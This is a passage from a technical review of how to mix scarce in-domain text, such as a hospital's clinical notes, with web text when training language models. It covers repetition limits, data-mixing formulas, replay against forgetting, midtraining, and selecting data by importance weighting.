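At 15 passes the notes use 4.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens, a weight of 4.5 percent. Halving or doubling that weight would lose only a few billion effective tokens. The real training runs also had a broad optimum. Sedova and colleagues tested a 101-million-parameter model with two scarce corpora, Wikipedia and scientific papers. A wide range of passes did at least as well as the best run with 10 percent less training, and the range was especially wide for small corpora. They also used the formula to choose the number of passes for each corpus separately, 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers. This mixture did better than the best one from a search that kept the two corpora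 in proportion to their sizes.

Sedova and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of each training run and predicted the second half. They compared the formula with three others adapted from earlier work. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. It also gives the share of training tokens wasted by using the formula's mixture weight, compared with a run that used the best weight throughout.

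| Formula | R², German | R², mathematics | Tokens wasted (median) | Tokens wasted (worst tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.88 | 26% | 76% or more |
| Repetition lowers the exponent | 0.72 | 0.55 | 31% | 95% or more |
| Generic and in-domain text count the same | −40.7 | −0.49 | 47% | 98% or more |
| Repeated text counts as new | 0.78 | 0.78 | 88% | 99% or more |

A formula that predicts the loss fairly well can still lead to a poor choice of mixture weight. The formula that counts repeated text as new had the second-best R² on German but wasted 88 percent of the tokens, presumably because it makes a high mixture weight look harmless. The new formula is clearly the best of the four, although a median waste of 26 percent is still a lot of computing. The effect on the loss is smaller. If estimation error falls with the 0.3 power of the number of tokens, wasting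 26 percent of them raises that error by about 9 percent.

Predictions for larger models were less accurate. When Sedova and colleagues fitted the version for several model sizes to all but the largest model and then predicted the largest model's results, R² was 0.65 for German and 0.73 for mathematics. Modelling repetition hardly helped, since R² was 0.59 and 0.71 with the formula that counts repeated text as new. Developers need this kind of prediction because they want to test small models and train a large one.

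The formula also cannot represent overfitting or distribution mismatch, both of which matter to the hospital group. At a fixed mixture weight, the effective number of tokens always grows during training, so the predicted loss always falls, even where overfitting makes the measured loss rise. Because the formula has no separate term for mismatch, the predicted loss on the notes approaches the same value with enough web text, whether the group has 3 million tokens of notes or 3 billion. The formula should therefore be reliable only within the range of the runs used to fit it.

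The limit of 15 to 20 passes does not apply everywhere either. Sedova and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warm-up. Many developers lower it towards the end, which may change the optimum. With only 120 million tokens in the two scarce corpora of the last test, the best number of passes was about 30. In the earlier Apple experiment with PubMed Central, fine-tuning on 14 million tokens worked best at 3 percent of 120 billion tokens, or about 257 passes. That model was trained on the medical articles only at the end, so the right number of passes also depends on when the in-domain text is introduced.

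### Small experiments can mislead

A common way to choose a mixture is to try several weights in short runs and use the best one in the full run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) showed why this fails when one corpus is scarce. They mixed FineWeb with either 117 million tokens of WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles, or 120 million tokens of medical abstracts from PubMed. Their models had 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters, and the full runs were about 3.8 billion tokens long.

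The largest model did best with 15 percent WikiText in the full run, but with WikiText alone in a run one sixteenth as long. The short run had only 232 million tokens, so training on WikiText alone took two passes, and the model gained more from high-quality text it had seen at most once before than from web pages. In the full run, training on WikiText alone would have taken 32 passes.

Zhou and colleagues addressed this by shrinking the scarce corpus along with the run. With one sixteenth of the WikiText and one sixteenth of the tokens, each weight repeats the WikiText as many times as it would in the full run. The short run's best weight was then off by 10 percentage points instead of 85. For a model with 757 million parameters, the error was 5 points instead of 75. The hospital group could test weights on 19 million tokens of notes in runs of 6.25 billion tokens. Each test would take a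 sixteenth of the final run's compute, so testing eight weights would take half.

The method did worse than ordinary short runs for the smallest model, which needs many passes and had too little distinct text left after the shrinking. For the largest model, ordinary experiments matched the method once they included two run lengths. For each weight, these used 19 percent as many tokens as a full run, compared with 6 percent for the single shrunken run. With four run lengths, ordinary experiments came within 3 percentage points of the best weight, but used 94 percent as many tokens as a full run. Most of the results come from single runs. Zhou and colleagues measured only the loss on the scarce domains, so their results do not show whether the same weights are best for practical tasks.

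Their best number of passes was about 5 for the two largest models, while Sedova and colleagues report 15 to 20. The length of training relative to model size probably explains most of the difference. The table compares the two sets of runs.

| Experiment | Model size | Training tokens per parameter | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, WikiText | 1.17 billion | 3 | 5 |
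| | 757 million | 5 | 5 |
| | 124 million | 30 | 11 |
| | 30 million | 125 | 24 |
| Sedova and colleagues, 50 million German tokens | 539 million | 100 | 20 |
| | 101 million | 100 | 19 |

A model with many parameters per training token can memorize a small corpus in a few passes, while one that trains for longer relative to its size can use more passes. The corpora and training methods also differ, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, the hospital group's best weight would be near 5 percent for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model would get about 12 tokens per parameter in the same run, and its best number of passes might be 5 to 11, which is a weight of 1.5 to 3.3 percent.

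### Do mixing methods beat equal shares?

Other researchers have looked for the best mixture of several plentiful sources, with less encouraging results. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared equal shares with five existing methods for setting the shares. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of sources such as arXiv papers, books, code and Wikipedia, and scored them by average perplexity across the sources in each combination.

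No existing method beat equal shares on all six combinations. Skill-It, which first measures how much training on each source helps with the others, did so on five. Grid search, which tries several mixtures and picks the best, won on four, as did Data Mixing Laws, which fits a formula to several training runs. DoReMi, which gives more weight to sources on which the model lags behind a reference model, won on three, and DoGE, which compares the directions in which the sources push the parameters, won on one. DoReMi also had the largest shortfall, on a mixture of web pages, code and Wikipedia, where its perplexity was 6.9 points higher than the 41.6 from equal shares.

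Chen and colleagues found that the underlying formulas were sound. The formula in Data Mixing Laws explained 99 percent of the variation in loss when fitted to actual runs. The methods that adjust shares during training also assume a suitable formula, but often set its constants inaccurately. Chen and colleagues therefore built Aioli, which estimates the constants from the losses so far in the same run. It beat equal shares on all six combinations, but only by 0.27 points on average, less than 1 percent of the average perplexity.

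The hospital group still has to consider the mixture weight. Equal shares are a strong choice when every source is plentiful and the goal is good average performance across them. The group cares about one domain, and an equal share would mean 167 passes over its notes. The runs were also short, at about 82 million tokens for the mixtures of two or three sources. The results still support comparing any method with a simple baseline, and a fixed number of passes is a sensible one for scarce text.

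### Why sources interact

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, investigate why the loss on one domain depends on the shares of all the others. They treat training as learning many skills, a few very common and most rare. Domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but differ in the rare ones. The rare skills of different domains compete for the network's limited capacity, so raising one domain's share leaves less room for the others. The model also learns rare skills less precisely if it has seen few examples of them, which shifts the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn.

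A simplified version of their theory shows how capacity depends on the mixture weight. Suppose two domains share no skills and are equally hard, and the loss on each falls with the one-third power of the capacity it gets. Minimizing the total loss gives a domain with 4.5 percent of the tokens about 9 percent of the capacity, so the first few percent of weight bring a more than proportional benefit. Dai and Zheng fitted measured losses more accurately than earlier formulas did, with fewer constants, and used results from smaller models to choose good mixtures for larger ones. Their theory assumes that models see each example only once, so it explains competition between domains but not the effect of repetition.

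Some domains help each other when combined. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, compared 52 open models with known training mixtures on 11 benchmarks, and modeled each domain as changing the rate at which more training data improves a benchmark score. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, model size and total tokens alone explained 41 percent of the variation in scores among unseen models, and adding the mixture raised this to 92 percent. Code and mathematics increased the rate of improvement, while books and encyclopedias slowed it. Combining code with mathematics, or code with scientific text, helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

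These are mostly correlations between models that differ in many ways, although 30 of the 52 belong to a family whose developers deliberately removed particular kinds of text. The coefficient for mathematics on HumanEval is almost three times that for code, but it applies per unit of the training mixture, and mathematics is usually a small part of that mixture. Hamidieh and colleagues also trained new models on the mixtures that their formula rated best and worst, and the models ranked as predicted.

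The 2023 study of repetition also found that when English text was scarce, replacing some of the repeated text with Python code could have the same effect on language tasks as doubling the amount of training text. So what the hospital group puts in the remaining 95 percent of the mixture may matter as much as the exact weight of its notes.

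## Should in-domain text come in from the start or only at the end?

Developers choose when to use in-domain text as well as how much. Most save it for a fine-tuning phase at the end, but they can also mix it into pretraining from the start or add it partway through.

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of late adaptation in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They gave a pretrained model a second phase of pretraining on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or reviews. This improved results on eight classification tasks, and further pretraining on each task's unlabelled text improved them again.

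### Why stopping partway beats either corpus alone

Training moves a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the program works out which change would lower the loss on a batch of text and moves the parameters a short way in that direction. The learning rate sets the length of the move. Grangier and Iter use this to limit how far fine-tuning can take a model from its generic starting point:

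distance from the generic model ≤ λ × n × g

Here λ is the highest learning rate, n is the number of steps, and g is the size of the largest update before the learning rate scales it. The bound holds because n steps cannot move the parameters farther than the sum of the step lengths. If the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, a model near the generic one also has nearly the lowest possible loss on web text. The number of steps therefore controls the balance between mismatch and estimation error, much as the mixture weight does.

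The example of estimating 1,000 unknown numbers shows why it can be best to stop partway between the generic and in-domain averages. The estimate starts at the average of a million generic examples, and each step moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to the average of 10,000 in-domain examples. After k steps, the generic average has a weight of 0.9^k.

| Steps | Weight left on the generic average | Error |
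|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.078 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.100 |

Four steps give the best weight. After 11 steps, the estimate is worse than the generic average it started from. With 100,000 in-domain examples, it would be best to stop after about 17 steps. In Apple's PubMed Central experiment, the best share of training to devote to fine-tuning also rose with the size of the in-domain corpus.

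Finding the balance also takes less compute with fine-tuning. A single run moves gradually from the generic model toward the in-domain one, so the developer can find the best compromise by measuring the held-out loss along the way. Training on a weighted sum of the two losses takes a separate run for each weight tried.

### Overfitting and forgetting

During fine-tuning, the model may overfit its small in-domain corpus, or it may forget, which means that its loss on generic text rises.

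Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured both in 1,500 runs for *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on RedPajama-v2, then fine-tuned them on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from each of 12 domains. In every run the held-out loss on the domain fell and then rose again within 12,000 steps.

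Mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, a technique known as replay, prevented most of the forgetting. Bethune and colleagues fitted the formula

rise in web loss = A × F^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

where F is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of replayed text. The other letters are constants for each domain. Replay multiplies N in the formula, so it protects a model in the same way as extra parameters would. For PubMed Central, B is 474, and replaying 1 percent of web text protects a model as well as making it 5.7 times larger. By these constants, fine-tuning the smallest model on 30 million tokens of medical articles raises its web loss by 0.38 without replay and by 0.16 with 1 percent. For the largest model the rise is 0.09 without replay and 0.07 with it.

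Forgetting is not inevitable. According to *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), earlier studies found substantial forgetting in some settings, but in others continued next-token training preserved knowledge better than training on labelled examples did.

Replay can also lower the loss on the target, so it may help even a hospital group that only wants to predict its own notes. This effect was usually small in the experiments of Bethune and colleagues, though it was visible with 900,000 tokens of company emails and stronger for small models. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found larger gains. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, with only 4 million distinct tokens from the target domain. Each replayed token replaced one pretraining token, so the total number of training tokens stayed the same.

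They expressed each gain as a data efficiency, the factor by which the target corpus would have to grow for ordinary fine-tuning to do as well. The data efficiency of replay was 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. They also continued pretraining the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 200 million tokens of Basque, about two thirds the size of the hospital group's collection. Replaying web text raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by 2 percent.

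### Mixing from the first token

The researchers who ran the English-to-Japanese experiment also tested early mixing. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, mostly from Dolma. The in-domain text was chemistry, written music or mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens of each, as much as the hospital group has. It made up between 0 and 5 percent of the training tokens, and 5 percent meant about 33 passes over that text. They then fine-tuned every model on the same in-domain text until its held-out loss stopped falling.

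The table compares early mixing with web pretraining followed by fine-tuning. The compute factor is how many times fewer pretraining tokens the early-mixed model needed to match the other model's best result. The last column shows how far the smaller model closed the gap to a three-billion-parameter model that was pretrained only on web text and then fine-tuned.

| Domain | Reduction in loss | Compute factor | Gap to the larger model closed |
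|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 | 23% |

On proofs, the small model beat one three times its size. But the reductions in loss are small. If the loss were 2, a 2 percent reduction would be 0.04, which lowers perplexity by about 4 percent. The other two columns look more impressive because loss falls slowly with compute and model size, so matching even a small reduction takes much more compute or a much larger model. Accuracy on related multiple-choice tests rose by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory. The researchers' employer sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that customers should put their data into pretraining.

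Early mixing seems to work mainly by reducing overfitting. Models pretrained only on web text began to overfit after about five fine-tuning passes over the domain text. Models that had already made 33 passes over it during pretraining overfitted less, because web text had separated the repetitions. They also started fine-tuning with a lower loss on the domain, needed to change less, and forgot less of the web text.

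Early mixing helped more when the web corpus contained less text resembling the domain. In the Japanese experiment, models with 160 million parameters learned translation from one billion tokens of paired sentences. Mixing those pairs into pretraining lowered the final loss by about 2 percent when a tenth of the ordinary text was Japanese, and by about 5 percent when a thousandth or less was. Text like a hospital's private notes is rare on the web, which favours early mixing.

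When the researchers repeated the music experiment with smaller corpora of 3 million and 30 million tokens, early mixing helped in runs of 40 billion tokens, but from 120 billion onwards its benefit shrank and sometimes became a loss. Even at a 0.1 percent share, a run of 200 billion tokens repeats the 3-million-token corpus 67 times. For the 30-million-token corpus, pretraining on web text for 180 billion tokens and then using a 1 percent share of music for the last 20 billion worked better than early mixing. That schedule makes about seven passes over the music, the same as a 0.1 percent share throughout, so timing seems to matter apart from repetition. Models still overfit the 3-million-token corpus.

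Early mixing helped Kotha and Liang even though they had only 4 million target tokens. Starting from a schedule with all the target text at the end and no replay, they measured a data efficiency of 1.85 for mathematics and 2.06 for instruction following after adding replay alone. Also moving some target text into the first stage raised these to 2.49 and 4.80, while code stayed at 1.53. The length of the runs probably explains the difference from the music result, since 4 million tokens are 0.1 percent of a 4-billion-token run but only 0.002 percent of a 200-billion-token one. Early mixing would suit the hospital group in a 100-billion-token run, where its notes would be 0.3 percent of the text, but not in a 10-trillion-token run, where they would be 0.003 percent.

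Replay was not a substitute for early mixing in the music experiment. Replaying 10 percent of web text during fine-tuning helped the web-pretrained model, but that model still did clearly worse than the early-mixed model without replay. Kotha and Liang's results agree with this, because replay no longer helped once three quarters of the code had gone into the first stage.

The learning rate complicates all these comparisons. Developers usually lower it towards zero at the end of pretraining and raise it again for fine-tuning. When Kotha and Liang instead used one continuous schedule with a sharp drop over the last 10 percent of training, data efficiency rose by a factor of 2.8 for instruction following, 6.4 for mathematics and 9.9 for code. For mathematics and code, these gains were larger than those from any change in the order of the text. Some of the disadvantage of adding in-domain text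 late may therefore come from restarting the schedule. Kotha and Liang ask developers to release models from before the final drop because these would make better starting points.

The hospital group may be able to decide on cost alone. At the price Jiang and colleagues paid, pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens costs about $114,000, while five fine-tuning passes over the notes cost less than $900. If the group is going to pretrain a model anyway, mixing in the notes adds almost nothing to the cost. Otherwise, it would be paying more than $100,000 to compete with free models trained on trillions of tokens.

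The data-curation researchers answer that a small model is cheaper to run, so early mixing pays for itself after about a trillion tokens of use. That is about 3,300 times the size of the hospital group's collection. The researchers' larger comparison model was also trained on only 200 billion tokens, far fewer than a model the hospital group could download.

### Keeping web text in a middle phase

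Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining, that mixes specialized text with general text. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, compared this with switching entirely to specialized text. They pretrained small models on C4, using 128 billion tokens in total including the specialized phase, and then fine-tuned them on either Python functions or school mathematics problems. The table shows the losses of the models with 160 million parameters.

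| Text before fine-tuning | Python | Web text, after Python | Mathematics | Web text, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 | 1.163 | 5.308 |
| Web text mixed with specialized text | 2.134 | 5.079 | 1.114 | 5.230 |
| Switch to specialized text alone | 2.219 | 5.369 | 1.159 | 5.326 |

Keeping web text in the mixture gave the lowest loss in every column. But the mixed phase for code began after 12.6 billion tokens and the full switch only after 83 billion, so timing may account for part of the difference. The web losses also show heavy forgetting throughout, with values above 5, or a perplexity of more than 150.

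Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that timing mattered a good deal. An 80 percent share of code gave the best result when it started after about 12 billion tokens, but did much worse than a 10 percent share when it started after 105 billion. This supports modest shares for a developer who begins with a finished model, although these tests used models with only 70 and 160 million parameters.

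The middle phase has to match the target domain. In a model with one billion parameters, a code mixture lowered the loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while mixtures of mathematics, instructions or general knowledge left it almost unchanged.

Liu and colleagues explain the reduced forgetting with an upper bound:

rise in web loss ≤ conflict + c × (starting loss on target − lowest possible loss on target)

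The conflict term is large when steps that lower the target loss raise the web loss, and c depends on the learning rate and on how sharply the web loss curves. A middle phase lowers the target loss before fine-tuning starts, so fine-tuning has to reduce it less. The smaller upper bound agrees with the measurements, though it does not guarantee less forgetting.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves a theorem about two models that both train on a specialized dataset after pretraining, where only one also had some of that dataset mixed into pretraining. After further fine-tuning on other data, the loss on the specialized dataset rises at least as much for the model without early exposure. The early-exposed model has formed separate features for the specialized data, and the proof assumes that the later data do not vary along those features, so later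 training does not change them. This could matter to a hospital group that first trains a model on clinical notes and then fine-tunes it to predict readmissions.

### How much web text to keep

Two groups have fitted formulas that predict the best share of in-domain text in continued pretraining. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, continued pretraining openly available Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on mixtures from six domains. They fitted

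loss = E + A/N^α + B r^η / D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and r the in-domain share. At a fixed share, this reduces to the Chinchilla formula. The last term falls as the share rises, and the small constant ε keeps it finite when the share is zero. The same form, with the generic share as r, predicts the loss on generic text.

Que and colleagues tested the formula on a 1.8-billion-parameter model with 5 billion tokens of music. The formula predicted that the best music share was 73.2 percent, which did give the lowest measured loss, 0.7309. The choice made little difference, since the loss was 0.7486 at 20 percent and 0.7398 at 80 percent. In a 10-billion-token run with chemistry as the domain, they allowed the loss on generic text to rise by up to 3 percent. The formula then gave a chemistry share of 92.4 percent, and the measured losses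 closely matched its predictions.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, recommend much lower shares. Their critical mixture ratio is the largest in-domain share that does not raise the loss on generic text by the end of training, beyond a small tolerance. They pretrained models on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code, then trained them on another 20 billion tokens of mixtures that included financial text. The critical share was 29.8 percent for a model with 460 million parameters and 34.9 percent for one with 940 million. For academic papers, which were more common in the pretraining corpus, the smaller model's critical share was 36.7 percent.

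The recommendations differ mainly because Gu and colleagues protect general ability, whereas Que and colleagues either ignore it, as in the music test, or allow it to decline slightly. A hospital group that only needs to predict its own notes has no reason to limit in-domain text to a third of the mix.

Gu and colleagues need two thirds generic text, while Bethune and colleagues recommend 1 percent. Part of the explanation is that Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 30 million tokens, and their formula predicts more forgetting with more fine-tuning text. They also accept more forgetting. Their formula predicts that web loss rises by about 0.05 even with heavy replay, which Gu and colleagues might not accept.

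Neither formula for continued pretraining gives a share for 300 million tokens of notes. Both groups had billions of in-domain tokens and did not need to repeat them, so their formulas leave out the overfitting that would limit the hospital group.

### When to make the switch

Generic training uses compute that could go to specialized text, so developers also have to decide how long it should last. Seto and colleagues divided a web corpus into 16 domains and used a formula to calculate this. For a budget of 720 billion tokens, they found that one 1.3-billion-parameter model should train on all the domains for 340 billion tokens. The remaining 380 billion would go to training 16 copies of that model, each on its own domain, or about 24 billion tokens per copy.

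Each specialist therefore trained on about 364 billion tokens, half as many as a general model that used the whole budget. The specialists' average perplexity on five specialized collections was still 9.33 percent lower than the general model's, with the largest gains on court opinions and arXiv papers. About 40 billion shared tokens were enough for specialists of this size to match a general model, but the best point to switch to in-domain text came much later. That point also depends on the budget. With a larger budget, the best number of generic tokens rises, but their share of the total falls.

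Waiting makes sense because a generic token improves all 16 future models, while a specialized token improves only one. Switching is worthwhile only once a specialized token lowers the loss on its domain 16 times as much as a generic token does. The hospital group has only one domain, so it should switch as soon as a token of notes helps more than a token of web text. But its notes run out, whereas the specialists never ran out of in-domain text.

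Seto and colleagues also tested how overlap between domains affects the switch. They had a small network memorize two lists of 80,000 invented phone numbers. When the lists were identical, more shared training always helped. When they overlapped by half or not at all and the budget was tight, accuracy was highest with 20 to 40 percent of training shared.

A long generic phase also affects how much a model gains later. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments, including continued pretraining on code and mathematics. Their formula for the final loss is

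loss = E + A × G^(−a) × S^(−b + c ln G)

where G is the number of generic tokens and S the number of specialized tokens. More generic training lowers the starting loss, but it also shrinks the exponent on S, so each further specialized token helps less. Including the term with c cut the typical prediction error by about a quarter for code and nearly half for mathematics. Models with longer generic training also had larger gradients when they started on code, which suggests that their parameters had settled in a region where small moves change the loss sharply.

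The formula predicts that with enough specialized text, a model with less generic training would eventually overtake one with more. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in runs that also enlarged the network partway through. They trained for up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation between runs hid any difference. So far, the result gives reason to expect smaller gains from a heavily pretrained model, but not to choose a less trained one.

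Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in which longer pretraining hurt. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on a set of science questions. Before fine-tuning, the longer-trained version had been better.

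Their explanation shows that the distance parameters move is an imperfect measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, perplexity on web text rose more for those with longer pretraining. The same distance can therefore do more damage to a model that was pretrained for longer. At high learning rates, longer pretraining also led to a higher loss on the fine-tuning task itself.

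They saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The smaller model's decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, but the larger one had trained on only about 430. If the decline begins at the same ratio in both models, which nobody has tested, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens, which is within the range used to train current open models. Where a developer has published intermediate versions of a model, the hospital group can fine-tune two of them on its notes and keep the one with the lower loss on held-out notes.

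## Can a generic corpus be filtered to resemble the target domain?

Most of the experiments so far used web text without selecting it for the target domain. A developer can instead pretrain on only the web pages most like the target domain. This reduces the distribution mismatch because the selected text is closer to T, but it increases the estimation error because there is less text. Grangier and Iter consider selection most suitable when the generic corpus is very large and far from the target. If the hospital group trains on 100 billion tokens, keeping 1 percent of its 10-trillion-token web corpus leaves enough text to train without repetition. Keeping 0.1 percent leaves 10 billion tokens, which the run would repeat ten times.

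### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is the statistical method behind most selection. It rests on an identity:

loss on T = Σ T(y) · ℓ(y) = Σ D(y) · w(y) · ℓ(y), where w(y) = T(y)/D(y)

Here ℓ(y) is the model's loss on a text y, and the sums run over all possible texts. The last expression averages the loss over generic text, with each text weighted by w(y). In the earlier example, "denies" has a probability of 0.5 after "patient" in hospital notes and 0.1 on the web, so its weight is 5, and every other continuation has a weight of 0.56. Weighting the web text this way gives "denies" a share of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, as in the notes.

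Reweighting a generic corpus can reproduce the target distribution only if every text that occurs in the target also has nonzero probability in the generic corpus. For example, no weighting of web text can supply a hospital template that was never put online.

Heavy weights also make the average noisier, and Leslie Kish's formula measures by how much. A weighted average of independent losses, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ² Σw²/(Σw)². A plain average of n_e losses has a variance of σ²/n_e. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

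n_e = (Σw)² / Σw²

Of 1,000 web occurrences of "patient", 100 have a weight of 5 and 900 have a weight of 0.56. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,778, so n_e is 360. The 1,000 web examples are as informative as 360 from the hospital.

The loss is much greater for whole documents. Suppose the web corpus has 10 billion pages, and 200,000 of them, mostly case reports and sample notes, carry 90 percent of the total weight. Each of these has a weight of 45,000, and the other pages have a weight of about 0.1. The weights add up to 10 billion and their squares to about 405 trillion, so n_e is about 247,000. The hospital group has 680,000 notes of its own, so 10 billion weighted web pages would estimate the loss on T less precisely than the notes do. With 2 million heavy pages, n_e would be about 2.5 million, and the web corpus would be the better source. (The comparison assumes,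 as Grangier and Iter do, that losses vary about as much on web pages as on notes.)

This calculation assumes the weights are known, but developers have to estimate them from the in-domain corpus. To compute T(y)/D(y), the hospital group needs the probability of each web page under the distribution of its notes, and a model that supplied those probabilities would already be the model it wants. A classifier that separates notes from web pages avoids some of this difficulty, because its odds that a page is a note are proportional to w(y), and a constant factor doesn't affect training.

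The group could also get T(y) from a copy of the generic model fine-tuned on the notes. With no fine-tuning, every weight is 1 and the weighted corpus is the ordinary web. With a lot of fine-tuning, the copy overfits, and nearly all the weight goes to the few pages that most resemble particular notes. More fine-tuning therefore moves the selection from generic towards in-domain training, as it does when developers fine-tune the final model.

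### Selecting by log-ratio

The best-known selection method comes from work on n-gram models, which predict each word by counting short runs of words. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, trained one small model on in-domain text and another on a random sample of the generic corpus. They scored each generic sentence by

score = loss per word under the in-domain model − loss per word under the generic model

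and kept the sentences with scores below a cutoff. Their justification was Bayes' rule. If a share π of the generic corpus is really in-domain text, the probability that a given sentence s belongs to that share is π T(s)/D(s), which is π times its importance weight. Ranking sentences by weight therefore ranks them by the probability that they are in-domain. The developer does not need to know π, because the best cutoff can come from tests on held-out in-domain text.

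Dividing the log-ratio by the number of words was essential. Most generic sentences fit the in-domain model worse than the generic one, and each further word adds to the difference. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the log-ratio's correlation with sentence length was −0.92 without division and 0.04 with it. Selecting on the undivided log-ratio would pick mostly very short sentences, and it did no better than random selection.

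Moore and Lewis used 48 million tokens of European Parliament debates as the in-domain corpus and 3.4 billion tokens of newswire as the generic one. They tested the resulting models on later debates.

| Newswire used for training | Best perplexity | Share of newswire kept |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 135 | 100% |
| Lowest loss under the debate model alone | 124 | 36% |
| Klakow's method | 111 | 21% |
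| Lowest difference in loss | 101 | under 7% |

Klakow's method scores a sentence by how much removing it would hurt a simple word-frequency model's predictions of the debates. Selecting by loss under the debate model alone works less well, probably because it favours sentences that are easy for any model to predict. Random subsets always did worse than the full corpus, so the gains came from the choice of text. But Moore and Lewis compared only models trained on newswire. The 7 percent they kept was about 240 million tokens, five times the size of the debate corpus, and they did not report results for a model trained on the debates alone.

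Grangier and Iter show that this method is importance weighting with the weights rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding limits the damage when an overfitted in-domain model gives a few pages very large weights. But it also discards every low-weight page, and together those pages may account for most of the weighted loss.

### Influence functions

Influence functions answer a question about a single training text: how much would the loss on a test text change if the training text counted slightly more? The answer is

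influence of y on y′ = −∇ℓ(y′) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y)

The gradient ∇ℓ(y) lists how fast the loss on y changes with each parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Giving y more weight in training moves the parameters by −H⁻¹∇ℓ(y) per unit of weight. The dot product of this change with ∇ℓ(y′) is the influence of y on the test text y′, meaning the resulting change in the loss on y′. If the influence is negative, giving y more weight lowers that loss.

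Grangier and Iter argue that these scores are also approximate importance weights. They start with a generic model after one step of gradient descent on the notes with learning rate λ.

1. The step moves the parameters by λ times the average gradient of the notes' log-probability.
2. To a first approximation, the log-probability of a web page y changes by λ times the average product of its own gradient with those of the notes.
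3. This change is the log-ratio between the fine-tuned model and the generic one, which is the estimate of ln w(y).
4. If H is the identity matrix, the product of two gradients is minus the influence, so ln w(y) ≈ −λ × (average influence of y on the notes).

The second stage of the argument depends on taking a single gradient step, because the error of its approximation grows with the square of the distance moved, and after many steps the gradients no longer match those at the starting parameters. The last stage assumes an identity Hessian, meaning that the loss curves equally in every direction, which is far from true of large networks. Fine-tuning with a Newton step, which multiplies the gradient by H⁻¹, would remove the identity-Hessian assumption, but computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

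Read literally, the result also implies that training on any web page with a weight below 1 raises the loss on the notes. Grangier and Iter point out that developers don't usually see this. In the PubMed Central experiment, pretraining on ordinary web text lowered the loss for every amount of in-domain data up to 2.5 billion tokens, although most web pages are far less likely to appear in a medical journal than on the web. The approximation is more useful for ranking pages than for deciding how many to discard.

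Log-ratio selection normally uses many fine-tuning steps, which bring the estimated weights closer to T(y)/D(y) but increase the risk of overfitting to the in-domain corpus. If the group plans to fine-tune on its notes anyway, it may want the notes to influence the selection less, so that the selected pages add something the notes lack.

### Clustered importance sampling

All of these methods estimate a separate weight for every page. Grangier and colleagues simplify the problem by weighting pages in groups. Their method has five steps.

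1. Cut the generic corpus into windows of 1,024 tokens and compute an embedding for each.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters of similar text, then split each cluster into 64 smaller ones, and repeat. Four rounds give 64, 4,096, about 260,000 and 16.7 million clusters.
3. Assign the in-domain text to the same clusters and count the share that falls in each.
4. For each training example, draw a cluster at random according to the in-domain shares, then draw a random window of generic text from that cluster.
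5. Train the model on these windows in the usual way.

If a cluster has 2 percent of the notes but only 0.01 percent of the web corpus, its windows appear 200 times as often as in ordinary sampling. Drawing windows at these rates has the same effect on average as weighting the loss, but it makes training steps less noisy and avoids wasting computation on windows with tiny weights.

The method needs little in-domain text because it uses that text only to estimate each cluster's share. Fourteen million tokens make about 14,000 windows. If 1 percent of the target text belongs to a cluster, about 140 windows will fall in it, give or take 12, so the estimated share is off by about 8 percent of its value. The text inside each cluster comes from the generic corpus, which averages 130 million tokens per cluster with 260,000 clusters.

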